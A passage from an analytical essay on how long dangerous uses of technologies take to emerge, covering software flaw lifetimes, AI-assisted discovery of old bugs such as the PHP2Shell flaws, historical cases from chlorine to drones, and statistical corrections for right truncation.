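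*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a much higher rate of rediscovery. It examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that two or more people independently found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year. The two studies measured slightly different things, and the flaws they covered were very different. Browser makers pay for reports, so many people search the same code and duplicates are common. RAND's group chose flaws that it expected to stay useful, and it may have been better than most at finding obscure ones.

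The disagreement matters because governments keep some flaws secret to use for spying. If others seldom find the same flaws, this secrecy adds little risk to the public from rediscovery. If others find a fifth of them within a year, the case for telling the software's maker is much stronger. Neither estimate covers theft, which is how WannaCry's makers got the flaw they used.

### How long flaws sit in the code

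RAND counts time only from when the group finds a flaw, so it leaves out how long the flaw existed before that. Two studies of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, come closer to measuring that earlier period.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the versions of the code that introduced them. Sixty-two per cent were already there when the study period began in 1998. People took at least 2.6 years from then to report half of these older flaws.

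The rate of new reports about the old code fell over time, so the code was slowly getting safer. The figure of 2.6 years understates how long the flaws existed. Many must have been in the code for years before 1998, and Ozment and Schechter could only include flaws found by the end of the study.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022) covers far more software. It estimates when programmers wrote the faulty lines behind thousands of known flaws in eleven large projects, including Linux and the Firefox browser. The method can misdate any one flaw, but the researchers checked that it gives a good average over many. On average, flaws lasted just over four years from writing to repair. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic.

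The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant discovery rate would produce:

share of flaws still unrepaired after *t* years = e^(−t/m)

where *m* is the average lifetime. With an average of four years, half the flaws would be gone after 2.8 years and about one in 850 would last 27.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private group finds the flaw | Public disclosure | Average 6.9 years, middle half 1.5 to 9.5 |
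| Ozment and Schechter | Start of the study in 1998 | Report | Median at least 2.6 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Programmer writes the flaw | Repair | Average just over 4 years, from 2 to 7 by project |

The last two studies suffer from right truncation, a bias caused by including only cases whose delay has already ended. They leave out flaws that nobody has found, which are likely to be old or hard to find. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of repaired flaws was rising from year to year, along with the age of the code. This is not necessarily a bad sign, because a project that was clearing out its oldest flaws would show the same rise.

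Open code alone may not explain the short lifetimes. Hall and colleagues cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws those people report. The difference between Chromium and OpenSSL fits this. Google pays a large staff to search its browser for flaws, while OpenSSL for many years depended on a handful of people.

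### From disclosure to attack

Once a flaw is public, defenders race to install a fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. Hall and colleagues describe the usual compromise, coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and delays publishing to allow time for a fix.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports the average "time to exploit" a flaw, counted from the release of its fix. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and minus one day by 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the company's summary of its annual report, estimates that it was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers on average started exploiting a flaw a week before its fix came out.

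A single very early attack can make the average negative even when most attacks come after the fix. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The average is then minus seven days, although defenders had time to act in nine cases out of ten. The figure also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it does not show how likely a newly announced flaw is to be attacked.

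The true average could be lower still, because victims notice attacks late, so first use often happens some time before the first documented use. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before they were detected, and for 122 days in espionage cases.

Most of the fall from 63 days happened before AI models could do much of this work, so AI can't explain most of it. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Spies and criminals had already become faster, and more of them were buying or finding flaws that had no fix.

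### Old flaws and new searchers

In 2026 AI models began to find software flaws that people had missed for decades. In April Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, about a model it had released only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 17-year-old one in the related system FreeBSD, and a 16-year-old one in the widely used video program FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times.

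The OpenBSD flaw dates from about 1999, so it was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Their count could not include it, which is a direct example of right truncation.

Even a single flaw's age is not always clear. The mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, but it became dangerous only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Counting from 2003 would make the flaw 23 years old.

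Anthropic chose these examples because they were striking, so they are weak evidence of the average age of the flaws the model finds. The cost is perhaps more informative. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000 and also found several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. At these prices, it makes sense to search code that no expert would have spent months on. The average age of repaired flaws could rise at first, as people find the old ones.

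### The PHP flaws

About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server. According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026), the flaws affected versions back to 5.4. That version came out in 2012, so the flaws were at least 14 years old.

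People had come close to finding these flaws before. Calif's *php2shell* (2026), an account by the security firm that reported one of them, goes back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier flaw in how PHP limits its memory use. He considered it too serious to publish his attack. Twenty years later, a PHP developer saw the first signs of the new memory flaw while fixing a problem found by an outside audit.

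The developers did not fix it in 2024. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, explains why in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and calls the delay "a structural failure". Somebody had suggested that an attack might be possible, but nobody had found a way to carry it out, and other problems looked more pressing. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking older programs. The security team worked by consensus, could not agree which drawback to accept, and stopped and restarted the work for months.

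Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that uses AI models to look for flaws in widely used software. Twelve days later, on 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and from then on the Foundation's security staff made fixing it their first priority. The security firm Wiz sent another report on 24 August.

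Nobody seems to have noticed this flaw for about 12 of the 14 years, and for the other two, until August 2026, PHP's developers knew of it but did not know how bad it was. Their position was similar to the Admiralty's in 1854, when a committee turned down Cochrane's sulphur ships without a trial, so nobody learned whether they would work. The audits' main contribution here was to show what an attacker could do with a weakness that people had already seen.

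The reports came on the same day, which suggests that AI will make rediscovery more common. If many people point similar models at the same code, they will probably find the same flaws, and a flaw that one group keeps secret may not stay secret for 6.9 years. But the evidence is weak, because Calif and OpenAI were taking part in the same programme, and several groups found the processor flaws of 2017 within months of one another without AI. A single search also doesn't find everything. The Foundation had already had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but by its own account the full danger became clear only with the August reports.

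One of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. Poireault reports that the attempt came through a commercial anonymity service and that nobody knows how the sender learned of the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The second possibility would be more worrying, because secrecy during the repair would then have given less protection than the developers hoped.

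On 20 October an anonymous user of an internet forum leaked some of the details, and organisations including French public bodies and the University of Vienna took their websites offline. After the fixes came out the next day, the internet company Cloudflare counted hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks within two hours, and later millions.

These numbers measure interest better than damage. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that, as far as he could tell, none of the publicly available attack programs worked, and that he had seen successful attacks only on decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported something similar. But there may have been real victims. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets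 in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

Whittaker says mass attacks were avoided because large web hosts received private warnings before the release and because, by luck, the flaws were hard to exploit. That difficulty may offer less protection in future if AI models can both find flaws and write the attacks that exploit them.

The search for flaws has also created work for PHP's small security team. From 1 July to mid-October, before the release of the PHP2Shell fixes, the team published 15 flaws and went through more than 100 reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every repair.

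People keep finding old flaws in PHP. In May 2026, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) described a separate flaw that Calif had found with the help of AI. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). One of these existed because the October repair was incomplete. PHP versions before 8.2 will get no official fix for the October flaws, so websites that still run those versions will remain open to attack until their owners upgrade.

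## What do the cases add up to?

In the cases dated so far, the median delay between a capability's appearance and its first dangerous use was 27 years, with a range of three and a half to 141 years. These figures depend heavily on which cases are included and when each delay is taken to start, so they are only rough estimates.

The table combines sixteen cases, with years from appearance in brackets. "By" means the danger may have been recognized before the date given. "Supply" is roughly when people outside the laboratory could get the thing in quantity, and a dash means there is no separate date.

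| Case | Appearance | Recognition | Official recognition | First use | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1774 | 1862 (88) | 1899 (125) | 1915 (141) | 1909 |
| Sulfur mustard | 1822 | By 1917 (95) | 1899 (77) | 1917 (95) | 1917 |
| Radio jamming | 1896 | By 1901 (5) | No date | 1901 (5) | 1900 |
| Radio interception | 1896 | 1899 (3) | 1904 (8) | 1902 (6) | 1900 |
| Bombing from aeroplanes | 1903 | 1911 (8) | 1899 (−4) | 1911 (8) | 1910 |
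| Hijacking | 1903 | By 1931 (27) | 1973 (69) | 1931 (27) | 1919 |
| Airliners as weapons | 1903 | By 1974 (70) | 2001 (98) | 1974 (70) | 1919 |
| Tabun | 1936 | By 1937 (under 1) | 1937 (under 1) | 1980–88 (about 48) | 1942 |
| Nuclear fission | 1938 | 1939 (under 1) | 1939 (under 1) | 1945 (7) | 1945 |
| V agents | 1952 | By 1954 (2) | By 1954 (2) | 1990s (about 40) | 1954 |
| Nitazenes | 1957 | By 1961 (4) | 1961 (4) | 1998 (41) | – |
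| Memory overflow | 1961 | 1972 (11) | 1988 (27) | 1988 (27) | – |
| Self-copying programs | 1971 | 1975 (4) | 1988 (17) | 1986 (15) | – |
| Extortion by public-key encryption | 1977 | 1996 (19) | No date | 2006 (29) | – |
| Leak through processor speculation | 1995 | 2017 (22) | No date | None well documented (over 31) | – |
| Armed consumer drones | 2013 | 1990s (about −20) | No date | 2016 (3.5) | – |

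Some of these entries are judgement calls. Samuel Byck's failed attempt in 1974 counts as the first use of an airliner as a weapon because first use includes attempts. The 1899 declarations count as official recognition of mustard gas and of bombing from aeroplanes, though they named neither. The table omits radar because detecting an aircraft does not itself harm anyone.

### Changing the start date

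Ten of the cases have a separate supply date. Some of these dates are rough, and the one for fission is the date of the first working bomb, which was expensive. The next table gives the median delay in years, with the range in brackets.

| Delay to | All cases, from appearance | Ten cases, from appearance | Same ten, from supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 6.5 (−20 to 95) | 6.5 (under 1 to 95) | 0 (−47 to 55) |
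| Official recognition | 12.5 (−4 to 125) | 8 (−4 to 125) | −5 (−18 to 82) |
| First use | 27 (3.5 to 141) | 33.5 (5 to 141) | 4 (under 1 to 55) |

The median wait for the first dangerous use falls from about 34 years to four if we count from when the capability became easy to get. By then, somebody had written down the danger in at least half of the ten cases. So a government that starts to worry only at that point may have a few years to prepare, and it would usually find that a written warning already exists.

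The median wait between recognition and first use was about ten years. In four cases it appears to be zero, but only because nobody has found a record of the idea older than the act. People probably saw the danger sooner than the records show, which would make the true waits longer.

### How much sixteen cases can support

The fifteen completed waits for first use are not a random sample, nor are they independent of one another. For example, the same war ended the waits for chlorine and mustard, and dates for two of the computing cases come from Robert Morris's worm of 1988. If the waits were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent range for the median would run from about 7 years to about 48.

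The results also depend on how each case is defined. If the whole organophosphate family, which dates from 1854, replaced tabun in the table, the median time to official recognition would rise from 12.5 years to 22. If "bombing from aeroplanes" became "bombing from the air", first use would move to Austria's balloon bombs of 1849, which CNA, an American defence research organisation, counts as the first air-dropped bombs, and the delay would become minus 54 years.

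The cases therefore support only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The first dangerous use of a capability has typically come years or decades after the capability appeared, and occasionally more than a century after. In a list like this, the difference between a median of 20 years and one of 35 is not meaningful.

### Famous cases and secret ones

People remember poison gas and hijacking because of the harm they caused. A capability that could do great harm but never has is unlikely to be in anyone's list of cases, and its delay has not ended yet. Leaving such cases out makes the typical delay look too short. But writers also like stories in which a danger sat unnoticed for a century, which makes the typical delay look too long. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Processor speculation is the only case in the table without a documented harmful use, and it is included because its flaws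 were famous.

Secrecy has a clearer effect, since it makes recorded delays longer than the real ones. Admirals discussed Cochrane's sulphur ships in secret, and the US National Security Agency used the flaw behind WannaCry for years before the public heard of it. For most technologies, nobody has anything like the private records of secret flaws that RAND obtained.

Even well-kept records can date a use too late. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the exploitation dates of 3,756 software flaws to their sources. For 2,401 of them, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be years after attackers first used it. In an earlier run, one data feed recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, which affected 40 per cent of the dates. Correcting that mistake cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458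 to 86.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also cite a study that searched data from 11 million computers for attacks nobody had noticed at the time. It found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days.

### Why young technologies look fast

Right truncation, which affected the studies of open-source flaws, matters most for young technologies. A five-year-old technology can add only delays of five years or less to a list of completed cases, even if its dangerous uses usually take longer to discover. Epidemiologists have studied this bias closely because it distorts their figures early in an epidemic.

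*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in that group only if they died within 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within five. The later patients would therefore seem to have died faster even if the disease had not changed.

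The same thing happens with dangerous uses. Suppose that their delays follow an exponential distribution with a true mean of *m* years. For technologies that are now *a* years old,

share of uses found so far = 1 − e^(−a/m)

mean delay of those found = m − a / (e^(a/m) − 1)

With a true mean of 20 years, the results are as follows.

| Age of technology | Share of uses found | Mean delay of those found |
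|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22% | 2.4 years |
| 20 years | 63% | 8.4 years |
| 50 years | 92% | 15.5 years |
| 100 years | 99% | 19.3 years |

The discovery rate is the same in all four groups, even though the average delay falls from 19 years to 2.4. The shorter delay therefore doesn't mean that people now find dangerous uses eight times as fast.

The short delays are also very weak evidence about the true mean delay. If the true mean were 200 years instead of 20, people would have found only 2.5 per cent of the uses after five years, but the mean delay of those would be 2.5 years, almost the same as if the true mean were 20. The two cases differ in how many uses remain unfound, which a list of found uses doesn't show.

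*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that ignoring truncation in a fast-growing epidemic can understate the mean delay by up to half. For COVID-19 in early 2020, *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* put the average time from infection to symptoms at 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after. Charniga and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure would have suggested a 10-day quarantine, when 14 days were needed to cover 99 per cent of cases.

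In the pooled cases, the median delay before a dangerous use was discovered has not shortened. It is 27 years for capabilities that appeared before 1950 and 28 years for later ones. The longest completed delay fell from 141 years to 41, but the oldest capability in the later group dates from 1952, so no delay in that group could yet exceed 74 years.

### A collapse in time to exploit

The website Zero Day Clock has become a prominent example of dangerous uses apparently being found faster. It tracks the time from a software flaw's publication to the first confirmed attack. Its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives a median of 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 for 2021 and zero for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) called the trend a collapse and said none of that year's flaws had stayed unused for more than six weeks.

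That last result is almost inevitable. The project counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used, about 1.5 per cent of the total. To be counted, a flaw from early 2026 had to be exploited within a few months, whereas one from 2018 could be exploited up to eight years later. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* acknowledges in a note at the end of the page that incomplete observation biases the recent figures downward.

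Truncation cannot explain everything, because it removes slow cases but doesn't add fast ones. The project's percentages imply about 52 flaws from 2018 that attackers used on or before the day of publication, and about 260 from 2025. Either such attacks became more common or people got better at recording them.

Jericho (2026) argues in *Zero Day Clock* that record-keeping explains much of the drop in recorded delays. Hardly anyone was tracking exploitation systematically in 2018, so many early attacks got a date only when somebody catalogued them later. The US government's catalogue opened on 3 November 2021 with 287 entries. If attackers used a flaw within days of its publication in late 2018, but the only date on record is that first listing, the recorded delay is about three years. Late cataloguing therefore lengthens the recorded delays for old flaws, which adds to the effect of truncation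 in making newer flaws appear to be exploited faster.

Jericho works on a competing database, which lists 89 flaws exploited before disclosure in 2024, while the clock lists 320. Jericho concedes that proving the point would require the project's raw data. Attackers have probably become faster, since Mandiant's separate figures also fell, but how much faster is very uncertain.

### Counting the unfinished cases

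*VOStat* (2013), a description of statistical software for astronomers, distinguishes censoring, where an object is on the list but its value is incomplete, from truncation, where an unknown number of objects never got onto the list. The two problems are easy to confuse, and statisticians have a standard remedy for each.

Processor speculation is a censored case, because its wait for a first use has lasted 31 years and isn't over. Throwing it out would waste the information that 31 years have passed without a documented attack. The Kaplan–Meier method, from the 1950s, keeps it:

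1. List every capability with its date of appearance, and either the date of first use or the date when somebody last checked and found none.
2. Take the shortest delay that ended in a use. Divide the number of uses at that delay by the number of capabilities still unused and under observation just before it.
3. Subtract the result from one. This is the share that got past that point unused.
4. Do the same at each longer delay, and multiply the shares together as you go.

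In the pooled table, nine of the sixteen capabilities had been used within 29 years, which leaves 44 per cent unused. Processor speculation drops out at 31 years, so only six capabilities are still under observation when the V agents are used at about 40. That use therefore lowers the unused share by a sixth, to 36 per cent. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of flaws in JavaScript packages, explains that the median is the point at which the unused share first falls to 50 per cent. The median here is still 27 years, because one unfinished case among sixteen makes little difference, although twenty unfinished cases would make a large one.

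Using this method properly would require a register of capabilities compiled as they appeared, including the many that never harmed anyone. *Statistical Methods for Astronomy* (2012) also states that the reason for losing track of a case must be unrelated to the length of its delay. Historians who stop following a technology because it seems harmless would violate this condition.

The second remedy is for lists that contain only finished cases. The astrophysicist Donald Lynden-Bell published it in 1971, and it works backwards from the longest delay:

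1. For each case, write down its delay and its window, meaning the longest delay it could have shown by the date of the list.
2. Start with the longest delay. Consider only the cases that had a window at least that long, and find the share of them with exactly that delay.
3. Subtract that share from one. The result is the estimated proportion of delays that are shorter.
4. Set aside the cases with that delay, move to the next longest and repeat, multiplying the results.

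A hypothetical list contains eight ten-year-old technologies and four five-year-old ones, all of which somebody has misused. Misuse took less than five years for four of the older technologies and longer for the other four, while it necessarily took less than five years for all of the younger ones. In a simple count, two thirds of the delays are under five years. The method gives half, which is the proportion in the older group, the only group that could have shown a longer delay.

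The correction raises the median of the fifteen finished delays in the pooled table from 27 years to 95. Almost all of that increase comes from one comparison, because only chlorine and mustard are old enough to have shown a delay of 141 years, and chlorine did. Seaman and colleagues warn about this problem and advise cutting off the range at a delay that more of the cases could have shown. Without chlorine, the corrected median is 29, so the method needs far more data than these fifteen delays provide.

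More data would not reveal how many dangerous uses have delays longer than the oldest window. The method also assumes that delays do not depend on when a capability appeared, so running it on the whole list cannot show whether discovery is speeding up. A fairer test would compare the share of capabilities misused in each generation of technology over the same period, say its first ten years, but this again requires a list that includes harmless capabilities. Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected figures together, which would at least let readers see how much the correction changes the results.

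### Ordinary adoption

Economists have better data on how long useful technologies take to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. The 2008 draft gave a mean of 47 years and a median of 35.

The draft inferred when each technology arrived in a country from the shape of the growth in its use, which tends to be steep at first and flatten later, rather than from records of the first steamship or telephone. For steam and motor merchant ships, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method is rough, and the draft discarded nearly a third of its estimates because they put adoption more than ten years before invention.

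*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds a mean of 41 years and a median of 36. The averages for individual technologies range from two years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for ships.

Newer technologies seem to spread faster. In the 2008 draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter on average for a technology invented ten years later, and the trend was about the same before and after 1950. The most recent part of the trend must be exaggerated, because the data end in 2023 and leave out later adoptions. 4G, for example, dates from 2009, so it could not show a lag of more than 14 years. This truncation is a less convincing explanation for the nineteenth-century part of the trend, because even slow countries had time to adopt those technologies.

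The median adoption lag of 35 or 36 years and the 27 years for first dangerous use measure different things, so their closeness is not reassuring. Adoption lags are averages over many countries, whereas the wait for a dangerous use ends when the first person anywhere tries it. If a hundred countries had independent, exponentially distributed lags with a mean of 45 years, the first would adopt after about five months on average. Real countries' lags are not independent, but the first country will still adopt much sooner than the average one.

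People who adopt a tractor or a telephone already know what it is for. According to Fink and colleagues, the need for skills, money and supporting infrastructure slows them down. Adoption is therefore more like the spread of a dangerous use after somebody has shown that it works. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there then use it, which is much like separating first use from common use.

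Adoption data could be more helpful for estimating when a capability will reach small groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that states and large companies usually get new capabilities first, and that groups wanting to hurt people tend to be small. Chlorine fits this pattern, since Germany attacked with it at Ypres 75 years before the Tamil Tigers did in Sri Lanka. If useful technologies now become cheap and widespread sooner, small groups will probably get the dangerous ones sooner too, even if people are no quicker to think of harmful uses.

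## What made people notice?

Seven causes explain most cases in which somebody noticed a danger or acted on it, and they often occurred together. At Ypres, for example, the German army had both an urgent need and a ready supply of chlorine.

| Cause | Cases that fit | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Tabun, after Schrader's spill | Mustard gas, which raised blisters in 1860 and interested no army |
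| A rival who wants to embarrass someone | Maskelyne's interception and jamming of Marconi | HMS *Diana*'s interception of Russian signals, which had nothing to do with commercial rivalry |
| War or another urgent need | Chlorine, bombing from aeroplanes, nuclear fission | Tabun, which Germany never fired in the Second World War |
| A missing complement that arrived | Radar after the vacuum tube, mass extortion by encryption after Bitcoin | Cochrane's sulphur ships, which needed nothing new in 1812 |
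| A ban that moved demand | Nitazenes, after the bans on fentanyl-type drugs | The Moscow nitazene deaths of 1998, long before those bans |
| Imitation after publicity | Hijacking from 1968 to 1972, memory overflows after the public guide of 1996 | Processor leaks, which nobody exploited for 22 years after a published warning |
| A duty to report | Tabun, under the ordinance of 1935 | Nuclear fission, which reached officials within four months without one |

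The table starts from known dangers and works backwards to what made people notice them, which makes those causes look more powerful than they are. It omits laboratory spills that revealed no danger, for example, because nobody keeps a list of them.

Mustard gas shows that an accident may do little by itself to make people notice a dangerous use. In 1913, more than fifty years after Guthrie wrote about the blisters, a flask broke in a Berlin laboratory and put an English chemist in hospital for two months. His German colleague reported the accident to the German Chemical Society, according to the Changing Lanes newsletter *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (2024), and the German army used the gas four years later. But the newsletter gives no evidence that the report influenced the army. The accident may have mattered only because a war began a year later, or it may not have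 mattered at all.

Armies preparing for war also looked for inventions whose makers had other plans. In 1927 German enthusiasts for space travel founded a rocket club, which ran short of money in the Depression and demonstrated a rocket to the army in 1932. The launch failed, and the club turned down the army's contract, so the army hired away some of its best members, starting with Wernher von Braun. By 1944 V-2 rockets were falling on London. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the blogger dynomight, includes this story and another that fits none of the seven causes. In a 1904 book on airships, the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont proposed, apparently without prompting, that their main practical use would be war, including sieges and attacks on ships.

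Nitroglycerin is a clearer case of a missing complement. Ascanio Sobrero made it in 1847, but nobody could set it off reliably until Alfred Nobel did in 1863, and it stayed lethally unstable until he turned it into dynamite in 1867. The Prussian army used dynamite against French fortifications in 1870, 23 years after the invention of nitroglycerin but only three after that of dynamite.

People can learn about a danger from accidents, rivals and publicity. Wars, complements and bans mostly give them a reason or a means to act on something they could already have known. Both kinds of trigger matter because the pooled cases include long waits before and after people recognized the danger.

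### A simple model

A rough model shows how numbers, motives and skill combine:

discovery rate = people with access × share who try a harmful use each year × chance that a try succeeds

expected delay = 1 / discovery rate

The table works through two invented examples.

| | Specialists only | General public |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100 | 100 million |
| Share who try each year | 1% | One in a million |
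| Tries per year | 1 | 100 |
| Chance that a try succeeds | 5% | 1% |
| Discovery rate per year | 0.05 | 1 |
| Expected delay | 20 years | 1 year |

Each member of the public is ten thousand times less likely than a specialist to try, and a fifth as likely to succeed if they do. But the public outnumbers specialists a million to one, so it finds the dangerous use twenty times as fast.

The actual delay could be much shorter or longer than the expected one. If the specialists' rate stays constant, they have an even chance of finding the use within 14 years, but a 37 per cent chance of not having found it after 20.

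Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a model of the same form for technologies that could end civilisation. He assumes that *E* people, groups or states have access to such a technology, and that each has a chance *P* of using it in any year.

chance that nobody has used it after *y* years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

median wait ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

In *E*, Sotos counts only those with the "full stack", meaning they can both obtain the weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons he puts *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. For a hypothetical genetic technique, he puts *E* at roughly 180,000, the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

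If each of those people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using the technique, the median wait would be about 39 years. At one in a billion, it would be about 3,900 years. Nobody can measure such small chances, so the model is better for comparing situations than for predicting dates. Growth in access also shortens the wait. If *E* grows by 1 per cent a year, a median wait of 600 years falls to about 190.

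In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built a more detailed version for nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Nine security experts estimated how much AI would change these factors for one kind of attack. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, attempts and damage than about the chance of success, though this is partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

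### Where the model fails

If a use needs a complement that does not exist yet, no try can succeed and the discovery rate is zero. The expected delay is then

wait for the complement + 1 / discovery rate afterwards

Years of failed attempts can therefore make a technology look safe until the missing part arrives. If the hundred specialists had to wait 30 years for that part, their expected delay would be 50 years from the start, but still 20 years from the part's arrival.

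Estimating the delay from an average discovery rate can also mislead. Suppose half of all dangerous uses have a discovery rate of one per year and the other half have a rate of one per hundred years. The average rate is about 0.5 per year, which suggests a delay of two years, but the average delay is actually about 50 years.

The model also assumes that people try independently, but often they do not. The processor flaws went unexploited for about twenty years because exploiting them was hard, according to Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018). Then several teams succeeded almost at once. Intel told one team that it was the fourth to report this kind of attack within months, according to a *Wired* article that Gruber (2018) quotes. Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers, called the timing "a crazy coincidence".

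If the true rate had been one discovery every 22 years, the chance of three more within six months of the first would have been about one in 500,000. Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, offers a better explanation than chance. He compares the research to mapping an unknown world, where everyone starts from the same published work and so sees the same gaps. He writes that by the end of 2016, after years of papers on cache timing and on how processors handle forbidden reads, the flaw called Meltdown was "surrounded on all sides". But when he took the idea to colleagues in Graz in March 2017, they were all sceptical and busy, and finished other work first.

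People who use the same tools also tend to find the same things. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted in Willison (2026), said that the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week in about 2024 and five to ten a day by early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct. Tarreau said that cases of two people finding the same bug, which had never happened before, now occurred daily.

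If a thousand people run the same AI model over the same code, they will probably all miss whatever the model misses, so their searches amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries.

The people with the skill to do harm are often not the people who want to. Suppose that 1,000 people have access to a capability. A hundred of them have the skill, which gives them a 50 per cent chance of success, and a different hundred want to do harm. Across the whole group, 10 per cent try each year and the average chance of success is 5 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives five discoveries a year, or about one every ten weeks, but the true rate is zero because nobody who tries has the skill.

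Al-Qaeda's 1999 biological weapons programme was short of money and expertise. CTC Sentinel's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* reports that the group budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for its chemical and biological work. Its first microbiologist complained about the lack of money and achieved little, and his successor had only a bachelor's degree. The successor later approached someone at an Indonesian research institute, but that person refused to cooperate.

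Money and skilled recruits do not always enable a group to kill many people. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its sarin attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed 13 people, which CTC Sentinel (2026) calls a relatively small number.

### Money and organisational change

States find it easier to hire the skill they need, but they do not always use what they have well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it.

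Nuclear weapons cost a lot but require little organisational change, so money has been one of the main limits on their spread. Carrier warfare requires a lot of money and organisational change, and most navies chose to counter carriers with submarines and missiles instead of building their own. Suicide bombing is the most relevant example for small groups. Horowitz thinks the large organisational change it requires kept established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA from adopting it, while al-Qaeda did adopt it.

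An organisation's existing strengths can also keep it from seeing the best use of its own invention. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the British navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, so it first wanted aircraft to act as spotters for them. The Japanese and American navies saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield.

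Critics think the theory can confuse unwillingness with inability. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, dispute Horowitz's statistics on 233 terrorist groups. He used a group's age to indicate how rigid it was, but he counted from its founding to 2006 even if the group had lasted only a year. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of September 2001. Even if young groups are no more flexible than old ones, those 18 may have adopted it because they had seen it work, or may have formed in order to use it.

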